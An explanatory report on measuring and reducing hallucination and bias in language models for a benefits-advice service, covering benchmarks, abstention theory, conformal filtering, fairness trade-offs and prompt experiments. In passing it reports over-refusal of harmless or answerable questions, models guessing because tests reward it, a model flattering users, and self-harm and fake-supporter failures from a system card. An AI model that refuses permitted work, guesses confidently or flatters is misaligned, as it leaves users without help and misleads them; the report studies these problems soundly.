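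Anthropic's system cards include BBQ alongside tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. A deployer reading the BBQ results should look at both the ambiguous and the disambiguated questions. Suppose a model answers 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly but only 75% of the disambiguated ones. It would get 20 of every 1,000 ambiguous questions wrong. If 14 of those 20 answers fitted the stereotype, the bias score for ambiguous questions would be (2 × 14/20 − 1) × 0.02, or 0.8%, which looks excellent even though the model gets a quarter of the disambiguated questions wrong.

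The disambiguated result would be more worrying, because the model failed a quarter of the questions whose answers were in the text. The model may be too cautious, answering "can't be determined" because a question touches on age or religion, even though the story gives the answer. It could also have named the wrong person. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these errors, but the bias score helps to. If all 250 errors in 1,000 questions were abstentions, spread evenly, the score would be 0. If all 250 were stereotyped answers, 750 of the 1,000 answers would fit the stereotype and the score would be 50%.

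A model with a bias score near zero can therefore still be unhelpful about certain groups. In a benefits service, this would be over-refusal and possibly unequal treatment, because some benefit rules depend on age or disability and the answers must too. A deployer with such a model should be wary of adding another warning about stereotypes to the prompt. It might do better to instruct the model to use any personal detail the rules depend on, then test both kinds of question.

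BBQ's stories are based on stereotypes documented in the United States, some of which have no close equivalent elsewhere. Answering a multiple-choice question about a book club is also very different from ranking job applicants, and researchers use other experiments to study such decisions.

### Why scores go out of date or mislead

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models once most of them get nearly everything right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests designed to stay difficult for years now reach this point within months. To keep AA-Omniscience difficult, Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had mastered, repaired faulty ones and added new ones, bringing the total to 3,000. The changes lowered most scores, although the models were the same. Error rates on such a test, as on OpenAI's hard prompts, are higher than in ordinary use.

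A benchmark can be contaminated if its questions and answers are on the internet. A developer may train on them, even by accident, and the model can then recall the answers without knowing anything else about the subject. BBQ and SimpleQA have been public for years. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and when it made version 1.1, it removed the 600 it had already published.

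Artificial Analysis also compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of the new version when it launched in October. The two sets of scores were nearly the same, differing by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because models built before October would have had little opportunity to train on the new questions. Repeating the comparison a year later would be a better test for contamination.

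Graders also make mistakes, and some of these mistakes come from their instructions. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues printed require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. They also count "1.5" as wrong when the reference answer for a software version is "1.5.0". If a model says it doesn't know but adds that the answer could be one of two people, the reply counts as an abstention, though a user might well take it as a hint.

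Changing the grader can shift a model's scores even when the model stays the same. In June, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40, but Fable 5's accuracy and hallucination rate in the September comparison imply a score of about 43. Between the two, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its checks to a more capable grading model, which may account for some of the difference. It reported that most models' overall index moved by less than a point. Small leads on a leaderboard deserve little weight in any case, because with 3,000 questions, the random choice of questions alone could move Fable 5.2's net score by about two points either way.

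The largest gap is between the benchmark and the deployer's task. AA-Omniscience questions are in English and call for a name, date or number, and many of the sources are from the United States and Britain. Carers ask long, vague questions and leave out facts that matter. The benchmark's prompt also includes a mitigation, telling the model to admit when it doesn't know because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A deployer whose system prompt only asks for helpful, complete replies should expect more guesses than the leaderboard suggests.

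### How many questions a local test needs

A deployer should use benchmarks to shortlist two or three models, then test them on its own questions. The number of questions it needs depends on what it wants to find out. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that a test of *n* questions produces at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 2% of answers, the deployer needs 149 questions.

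Seeing an error is much easier than showing that a mitigation has reduced the error rate. The table gives approximate numbers for both. The last column assumes that the deployer tests each version on a separate sample and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| True error rate | Questions for a 95% chance of at least one error | Questions per version to detect that the rate has halved |
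|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 430 |
| 5% | 59 | 900 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |

Few organisations can get experts to mark 4,700 answers. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide information about the change. Suppose the old prompt gets 30 of 300 questions wrong, and the new one corrects 20 of these but gets 5 wrong that were right before. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the new prompt made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. So 300 questions are enough here, whereas separate samples would need about 430 each.

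These numbers apply to each group of questions that the deployer wants to judge separately. A set of 300 questions with only 15 about appeal deadlines gives a poor estimate for appeal deadlines, and running the same 15 twenty times measures how much the model's answers vary, not how it would handle new questions. Measuring a hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it also requires plenty of questions that the system can't answer. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% is based on only about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so it is uncertain by about four points either way. A deployer can create such questions by removing the relevant pages from the document collection, then count how often the model answers anyway.

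## What theory says can be achieved with a fixed model

A model that answers a question without the information it needs is guessing. Mathematical work on hallucination covers why training produces guesses, whether any system could avoid all errors, and how a deployer should decide which answers to let through. The main result on bias is that some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, regardless of the prompt.

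### Why training produces guesses

Four researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed the best-known explanation of hallucination. OpenAI published it in September 2025, illustrating it with SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

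They compare two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because software can read off the probability the model gives to each statement and label the statement valid if that probability exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and prove that:

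share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of test statements mislabelled − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ, a weak measure of calibration, is the gap between how often the model's own output scores above the cutoff and how often real text does.

The factor of two arises because a false statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E makes up more than 1/E of its output but only 1/(2E) of the test. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Training to predict the next word pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore write wrong ones.

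Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn those that appear in its training text. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how many do not appear. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species recorded only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

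The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appeared, though the facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. When a date is missing from the training data, the model still gives one because the text it imitates usually includes one. In a benefits service, the risk is greatest for unusual exceptions, which may appear on one web page or none.

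This bound applies to a model that has only been trained to predict the next word. Deployers receive a model that has also been trained to follow instructions, which can teach it to say "I don't know" and usually makes it less well calibrated. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for the model they receive.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, defines calibration by how often the model writes each kind of text. Its theorem doesn't rule out a good estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right, which is what a deployer needs. The paper's framework also defines truth only by the training documents. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, if those documents come from Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

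### Whether stating a penalty helps

Later training could remove more of these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward them. Under right-or-wrong grading, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, which creates an incentive to guess, but this doesn't show how much that incentive affected any developer's training. gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive.

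The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in each question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one and an abstention earns nothing. If the main benchmarks worked this way, developers would benefit from training models to adjust their guessing to the penalty for a wrong answer. A deployer can't change the training but can put the same instruction in its system prompt.

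Existing models follow such instructions poorly. Kalai and colleagues tested them on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored worse than a system that never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 frontier models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the stated penalty was 100 points.

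A model can also abstain more often for reasons unrelated to its stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% of questions. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it reduced them by less than a percentage point. Larger models may do better, and a deployer can check this by raising the threshold. The system should then answer fewer questions, and none that it declined at a lower threshold.

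Retraining can teach a model to follow stated thresholds, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). If the weights are fixed, the deployer can instead use ordinary software to compare a confidence estimate with the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but the estimate has to be good. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the software did worse at the 75% threshold than the "I abstain" line.

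Kalai and colleagues also tested a simpler mitigation that needs no confidence score. The system generates two answers independently, asks the same model whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Their scores imply that on SimpleQA this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This is a large improvement for two extra model calls per question. But with a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score would still be 42 − 9 × 14 = −84, so the system should not answer questions this hard from memory.

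### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompt. They treat a model as a computer program that answers every possible question, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct answer to each. A model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from the function's.

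The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. It numbers all possible questions and all the programs in a family broad enough to include every current model. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than program 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than program 1's, and so on, so every program gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question 100 differs from the answers of all programs from 0 to 100. Program 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so each program gets infinitely many questions wrong.

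The proof shows that there is a set of correct answers that none of these programs can match, but not that British benefit law is such a set. It also assumes that the model learns only from examples of questions and answers, and that it must eventually answer questions outside them. Xu and colleagues list natural problems that no current model can always solve, such as writing out every string of a given length, which takes exponentially more time for longer strings, but few deployers need a language model for that. Their corollary that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations through prompting has the same limits. It rules out a perfect prompt for every conceivable task, but not a very good one for a particular service.

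Abstaining is one way to avoid hallucination. OpenAI describes a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply when a model receives outside knowledge, for example from a database. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, similarly describes retrieval as an "escape route" from its inevitability proof. In practice, retrieval only partly prevents hallucination, because the search can miss the right page, the page can be wrong, and the model can misread it.

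Another reply is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but nobody asks them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough correct training data can make a model's chance of hallucinating arbitrarily small, even though the inevitability theorem holds. The proof uses a program that memorises answers, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. This refutes the idea that diagonalisation explains everyday errors, but it doesn't give a practical way to avoid them.

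Systems that can abstain still face a limit. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that no program can correctly answer every statement that the axioms of arithmetic either prove or refute, even if it may abstain on all other statements. A program that never errs must therefore decline some questions that have answers. Benefits questions are much easier, but a deployer faces the same tradeoff between errors and coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

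### When to answer and when to hand over

The right balance depends on what errors and handovers cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and passing the question to a member of staff costs C. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p) × L. The system should answer only if this is less than C, which means:

p > 1 − C/L

If a wrong answer about Carer's Allowance costs the carer £500 and a handover costs £10 of an adviser's time, the threshold is 1 − 10/500, or 98%. At 98%, answering costs 0.02 × £500 = £10 on average, the same as a handover. For a question about office opening hours, where a mistake might cost £5, the formula gives a negative threshold, so the system should always answer.

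The calculation assumes that staff are always right. If they are wrong 1% of the time, and their errors cost as much as the system's, a handover costs £15 on average and the threshold falls to 97%. C should also include the harm of waiting. If a long queue raises C to £50, the threshold is 90%, and the system should answer more questions itself.

As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a rule like this doesn't ensure that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose the system reports 99% confidence in a group of answers, but only 90% of them are right. Giving those answers costs an average of £50 each, while handing the questions over would cost £10 each, so overconfidence costs £40,000 over 1,000 such questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives the general formula for this loss, which in these terms is L times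 the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Here that is £500 × 0.08 = £40 per question.

Underconfidence costs much less than overconfidence. Handing over a question that the system would certainly have answered correctly wastes £10, while giving a certainly wrong answer wastes £490. A deployer that is unsure of the system's confidence scores should therefore hand over more questions. Checking the scores against a 98% threshold requires about 149 error-free answers from each group of questions.

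The engineer C. K. Chow proved in 1970 that a rule of this form is optimal for pattern recognition when a machine can reject items it can't classify reliably. Researchers call this the reject option. They often plot the choices it offers as a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among answered questions changes as the system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 questions in four groups, using the costs above.

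| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | £10,000 |
| 400, of which 99.5% are right | 2 | 0.5% | £7,000 |
| 300 more, of which 97% are right | 11 | 1.6% | £8,500 |
| 200 more, of which 90% are right | 31 | 3.4% | £16,500 |
| The last 100, of which 60% are right | 71 | 7.1% | £35,500 |

The best policy is to answer only the first 400. A deployer that required only 98% accuracy overall would wrongly answer 700, because 98.4% of those answers are right. The additional 300 questions fall below the threshold, but high accuracy on the first 400 hides their errors in the average. The threshold therefore has to apply to each question, or at least to each group of similar questions.

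The shape of the curve depends on how well the confidence scores rank answers. If right and wrong answers received the same scores, the error rate would stay near 7.1% no matter how many questions the system declined. Recalibrating the scores can correct the stopping point, but improving the ranking requires better information about each answer.

### Removing doubtful claims with a guarantee

A long answer may contain nine sound claims and one false one, and handing over the whole question wastes the nine. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete the doubtful claims. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a cutoff with a known error rate. To make 90% of answers free of errors, a deployer could proceed as follows:

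1. Collect 99 typical questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, and have people mark the claims that a trusted reference doesn't support.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if it has none. A filter must delete everything up to that score to make the answer free of errors.
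4. Sort the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
5. In the live service, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff.

A new answer also has a highest-scoring unsupported claim. If the new question resembles the 99 old ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the filter deletes it and every other unsupported claim. In general, for *n* checked answers and an acceptable failure rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 98% guarantee requires at least 49 checked answers, and with exactly 49 the cutoff is the highest score that any unsupported claim in them received.

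The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then deletes more. Suppose every answer contains one false claim and the scores are random. To catch the false claim 90% of the time, the filter has to delete about 90% of all claims. If only one answer in ten contains a false claim, it doesn't have to delete anything. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that better scoring, a stronger model and retrieved documents all help. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80–90% while keeping most of the original text. That is useful for a draft that an adviser will check, but well short of the 98% in the Carer's Allowance example.

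The 90% is also an average over all questions. A system could be right on 95% of 900 common questions and only 45% of 100 questions about appeals, and still reach 90% overall. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the method to give guarantees for specific groups of questions. The deployer has to choose the groups in advance and check enough answers in each.

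All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that future cases resemble the calibration cases and the order of the cases carries no information. A change in benefit rates, a new kind of user or a new model version can violate this assumption, and the formula does not detect this. After any such change, the deployer should check a fresh set of answers and reset the cutoff.

Deleting claims one at a time can also leave a misleading answer. For example, the filter could keep a true statement that carers may work part-time but remove the warning about the earnings limit. A related problem occurs in reasoning, where the filter may keep a conclusion but remove the steps it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by filtering according to a map of the links between claims, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026)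 observes that an accurate map may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours complete answers whose claims score well together, and reports more useful results than deleting claims afterwards. None of these methods detects an important fact that the model never mentioned.

### Conflicts between definitions of fairness

Theory offers less on bias, partly because bias has no single measure like a count of wrong answers. The clearest results concern predictions about people that can later be checked. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once unless the predicted outcome is equally common in each group or the predictions are perfect.

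For example, suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag applications that may contain a mistake, and delays those applications while staff check them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a mistake | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 150 | 75 |
| False flags | 100 | 50 |
| Share of mistakes found | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
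| Share of sound applications delayed | 12.5% | 5.6% |

The model finds the same share of mistakes in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable for both. Yet people in group A who made no mistake are more than twice as likely to face a delay. If *b* is the share of applications with a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes found and *v* the share of flags that are correct, then the share of sound applications delayed is:

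*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

When *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the result must differ. A prompt that tells the model to treat both groups fairly can change which measure is unequal but can't make all three equal. Retraining can't either, unless it makes the model's predictions perfect.

The deployer therefore has to decide, within the limits of discrimination law, which inequality does the most harm. If a flagged applicant goes a month without money, false flags may matter most. The deployer should also check where the figures for *b* came from. If staff used to examine group A's applications more closely, they would have found more mistakes there even if both groups made equally many.

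The answer-or-hand-over rule can also affect groups differently. If a model has seen little text about the circumstances of recent migrants, their questions will fall below a 98% threshold more often. Handing those questions over protects migrants from wrong answers but makes them wait longer. A lower threshold for them would shorten the wait but expose them to more errors, so it is better to add guidance that covers their circumstances or more staff to answer their questions.

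A deployer can still require the same answer when only the applicant's name changes. Removing the name from the request achieves this, apart from random variation. But a school, postcode or first language can also indicate the applicant's ethnicity, and removing names does not equalise the error rates in the table.

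## Experiments with prompts against false and unsafe answers

The simplest way to make a model decline questions it can't answer is to add an instruction to the system prompt, which a deployer can do in a minute and at almost no running cost. In experiments, such instructions prevent many wrong answers but also some right ones, and both effects vary widely between models. Prompts have worked better against harmful replies, judging by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which compares the same weights with and without a system prompt.

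### What an instruction can change

Adding "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure" to a prompt makes that reply more likely, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts of this kind, and whenever a model abstained, they asked again and made it guess. When those guesses were counted, the share of wrong answers varied only modestly between prompts. The prompts mostly affected which questions the model abstained on.

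The phrasing of the user's request also matters, and can have as large an effect as many mitigations. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) put impossible programming requests to 17 models in several framings. Hallucination rates differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34) between a documentation framing and two question framings. A deployer who tests a new system prompt with only one phrasing of each question may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for real users.

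Even prompts that ask a model to be truthful need testing. The methods *HACK* (2025) uses to induce hallucinations include deliberate typos, invented personas, and ten prompts that stress accuracy and truthfulness.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The most common instruction is some version of "If you don't know the answer, simply say 'I don't know'". It allows the model to abstain, which counteracts some of the tendency to guess that models learn in training. But it doesn't specify how unsure the model should be before abstaining, so models apply it very differently.

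Zong and colleagues tried it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that emphasizes little-known subjects. The table shows their results converted to counts per 1,000 questions. The I-CALM prompt is their own, longer alternative.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| | Permission to abstain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| | I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 |
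| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 555 | 444 | 1 |
| | Permission to abstain | 475 | 229 | 296 |
| | I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 305 | 658 | 37 |
| | Permission to abstain | 2 | 0 | 998 |
| | I-CALM | 217 | 230 | 553 |

On GPT-5 mini, a prompt sentence allowing the model to abstain removed 453 wrong answers and 227 right ones, or one right answer for every two errors avoided. Gemini lost one right answer for every 2.7 errors avoided. With the same sentence, Llama, a small open model from 2024, answered only two questions in a thousand, so a deployer can't assume that a prompt that works on Gemini will work on Llama.

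On GPT-5 mini, the exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. With the ninefold penalty suggested earlier for wrong answers about Carer's Allowance, the prompt raises the score per 1,000 questions from −4,200 to −350, but a system that never answered would still do better, with a score of zero.

### Thresholds and payoffs

A deployer can try to remove the vagueness by stating a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to answer only if their confidence of being right exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The wording used for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that.

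The researchers tried 20 other wordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. One wording told the model to type "5" to request help from an "oracle" model. Perhaps a request for help is easier to elicit than an admission of ignorance, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. High abstention at a threshold of 100% shows that the model follows the instruction, but not that it withholds its wrong answers first at the lower thresholds a real service would use.

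The I-CALM prompt gives the model a scoring rule. In the main version, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns 0.4. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when *p* is above 70%. The prompt also asks the model for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

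With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%, so asking for a score seems to prevent the model from abstaining indiscriminately.

Zong and colleagues report that, averaged over three models, I-CALM directs abstentions at wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative. That alternative is ordinary software that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and shows the same number of them. Most of the average gain comes from Llama, where I-CALM did 78% better. It did 16% better on Gemini and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini.

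I-CALM also does not clearly beat a single sentence giving the model permission to abstain. On GPT-5 mini, I-CALM kept 138 more right answers per 1,000 questions but let through 136 more wrong ones, so the single sentence was the better prompt for services where an error does more harm than a right answer does good. However, I-CALM still worked on Llama, where the single sentence failed completely.

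GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to use the payoffs to calculate when to abstain. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the break-even confidence from 70% to 99.4%, so the model should have abstained far more often. But it withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% at the lower penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* likewise found that a penalty of 100 points produced hardly any abstentions.

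Rewarding abstention worked much better. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40 points, GPT-5 mini withheld 78% of its wrong answers, while the share of right answers it kept fell from 90% to 68%. But a model that maximized its score would never have answered when abstaining earned 40 points, because a right answer still earned only one.

A deployer can therefore roughly adjust the model's behaviour by changing the stated reward, but has to find the right setting by experiment. If it calculates a threshold of 98% from the seriousness of an error and the cost of an adviser's time, it can't expect the model to follow that threshold just because the prompt states it. These tests also used short questions with one right answer each, whereas a reply to a carer may make ten claims.

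Deployers with an open model can train a soft prompt instead of searching for the right words. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their training lowers the probability of known false answers. It first favours "I don't know", then gradually shifts towards the correct answer so that the model doesn't learn to abstain from everything. A penalty also keeps the output close to the original model's. The trained prompts generally achieved a better balance of right answers, errors and abstentions than written instructions did. But two of the five test sets came from the same collections as the training questions, so part of that advantage may not carry over to a benefits service.

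### Answering only from quoted passages

A system that retrieves documents can use a stricter instruction, such as "Answer only from the passages below. First copy the sentence that supports your answer. If there isn't one, say so." The model then generates the rest of its reply with the copied sentence in its context, which makes a faithful answer more likely. Ordinary software can also check the quotation and block the reply if the exact words don't appear in the passages.

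This check catches invented quotations but not misused ones. For example, the software would approve last year's earnings limit if the model copied it word for word from an archived page.

The instruction can also make the model too reluctant to answer. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a model told to admit ignorance may do so even when the supplied documents are sufficient. This is likely with a carer's question, because one page may state the earnings limit and another may explain which expenses she can deduct, so no single sentence answers her. A better instruction would let the model combine several quotations.

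To measure how much it helps to tell a model to answer only from the supplied passages, a deployer has to run the same questions with and without that instruction, including some questions whose answers aren't in the passages. Grounding benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding can't measure this effect because they normally include the instruction in every task.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) offers a useful template for testing an abstention instruction. It compares a system that has neither an abstention instruction nor a software gate with versions that have the instruction alone, the gate alone, and both. Its main test has only ten questions of each type, too few for a deployer's purposes, because a version that made no errors on ten questions could still have a true error rate as high as 26%.

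### Asking the model to check its draft

The best-known method of self-checking is Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta published in 2023. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. The method works best if the prompt for answering the questions leaves out the draft, because otherwise the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

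Chain-of-Verification relies on models often answering narrow questions better than broad ones. When asked to list politicians born in a certain city, Meta's Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names right, but it was right about 70% of the time when asked where one particular politician was born. On list questions of this kind, Chain-of-Verification cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

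Llama 65B is far behind current models, which give many fewer wrong answers to begin with. The closest recent evidence is the experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which GPT-5 abstained whenever two of its own answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, this avoided about four wrong answers for every right one lost. GPT-5 mini, when given permission to abstain, avoided two wrong answers for every right one lost, but it is a smaller model and was tested on different questions.

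Both methods can miss errors the model learned from its training text, because the same model writes and checks the answer. If it learned a false earnings limit, it may well repeat that figure in the draft, the check and any second answer. Self-checking works best on guesses, which tend to change from one attempt to the next.

### The same weights with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's September card has the clearest published comparison of a model with and without its product's instructions. Anthropic first tested Fable 5.1 with no system prompt, then repeated the tests with a nearly final version of the prompt for claude.ai, its chat product. Both sets of tests used the same weights and left out the additional filters that Anthropic uses in its live services.

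| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Long conversations about self-harm handled appropriately | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Long conversations about child safety handled appropriately | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
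| Long conversations about election integrity handled appropriately | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The prompt reduced harmful replies from about 53 to 5 per 1,000 harmful requests, and added three to four refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. On a service where harmless requests on sensitive subjects outnumber harmful requests by more than about 14 to 1, the added unjustified refusals outnumber the prevented harmful replies. Most deployers would accept that, since a harmful reply usually does more damage than a refusal.

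Whether some of the replies counted as harmful were in fact harmful is debatable. Many of the failures without the prompt concerned illegal drugs. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly, and acknowledges that many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use. A drug treatment service might want some of the information that the claude.ai prompt suppresses.

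In the long conversations, another Claude model played a user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's experts had written. A conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. If the margin of 14 points is an ordinary 95% interval, the self-harm test probably had only about 50 conversations per version. Combining the two margins puts the improvement somewhere between 18 and 50 points, so it is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain.

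The same calculation for election integrity gives a change of between −10 and +6 points. This rules out an improvement as large as the one for self-harm, but not a small improvement. In one failure, the model repeatedly refused to write a list of fake supporters, but described how to make one while explaining its refusal. An instruction to refuse wouldn't prevent that, because the model was already refusing.

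The comparison is unusually well controlled, but it tests the claude.ai prompt as a whole. The prompt also covers other matters, such as formatting, and the results don't show which sentences made the difference. A deployer that wants to copy the effect has to guess which sentences to include, or remove them one at a time and retest, as Zong and colleagues did with their own prompt.

Anthropic designed the tests, wrote the prompt and graded the results. A lenient grader would matter less here than in a comparison between companies, because it would favour both versions of the same model. A bigger concern is that Anthropic revised the prompt before launch to correct faults its experts had found in testing. If the final scores come from similar conversations, they probably overstate how well the prompt handles unanticipated problems.

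None of these results measures factual accuracy. Anthropic reports an AA-Omniscience score for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, but doesn't compare scores with and without the claude.ai prompt. Prompts may also work less well against false replies than against harmful ones, because to follow a rule against guessing, the model has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer, and the question may give no sign of that. A rule against giving drug doses is easier to follow because the model only has to recognise that a question is about them.

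### Prompts as a stopgap

Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to reduce a model's weaknesses until it can train a better one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic says updates to the claude.ai prompt "largely dealt with" these problems while it worked on training fixes for later models. OpenAI also tried a quick prompt change in 2025, when ChatGPT became too flattering.

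Fable 5 was more likely than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and to apply diagnoses the user hadn't mentioned. New instructions in the prompt made both less frequent, but had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way of coping. Anthropic said it might have to address that tendency in training.

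Three months later, Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 still sometimes implied that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions. The company added another line to the prompt, which again only partly solved the problem. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 60% of the long self-harm conversations appropriately and Fable 5 handled 58%, a difference well within the margin of error.

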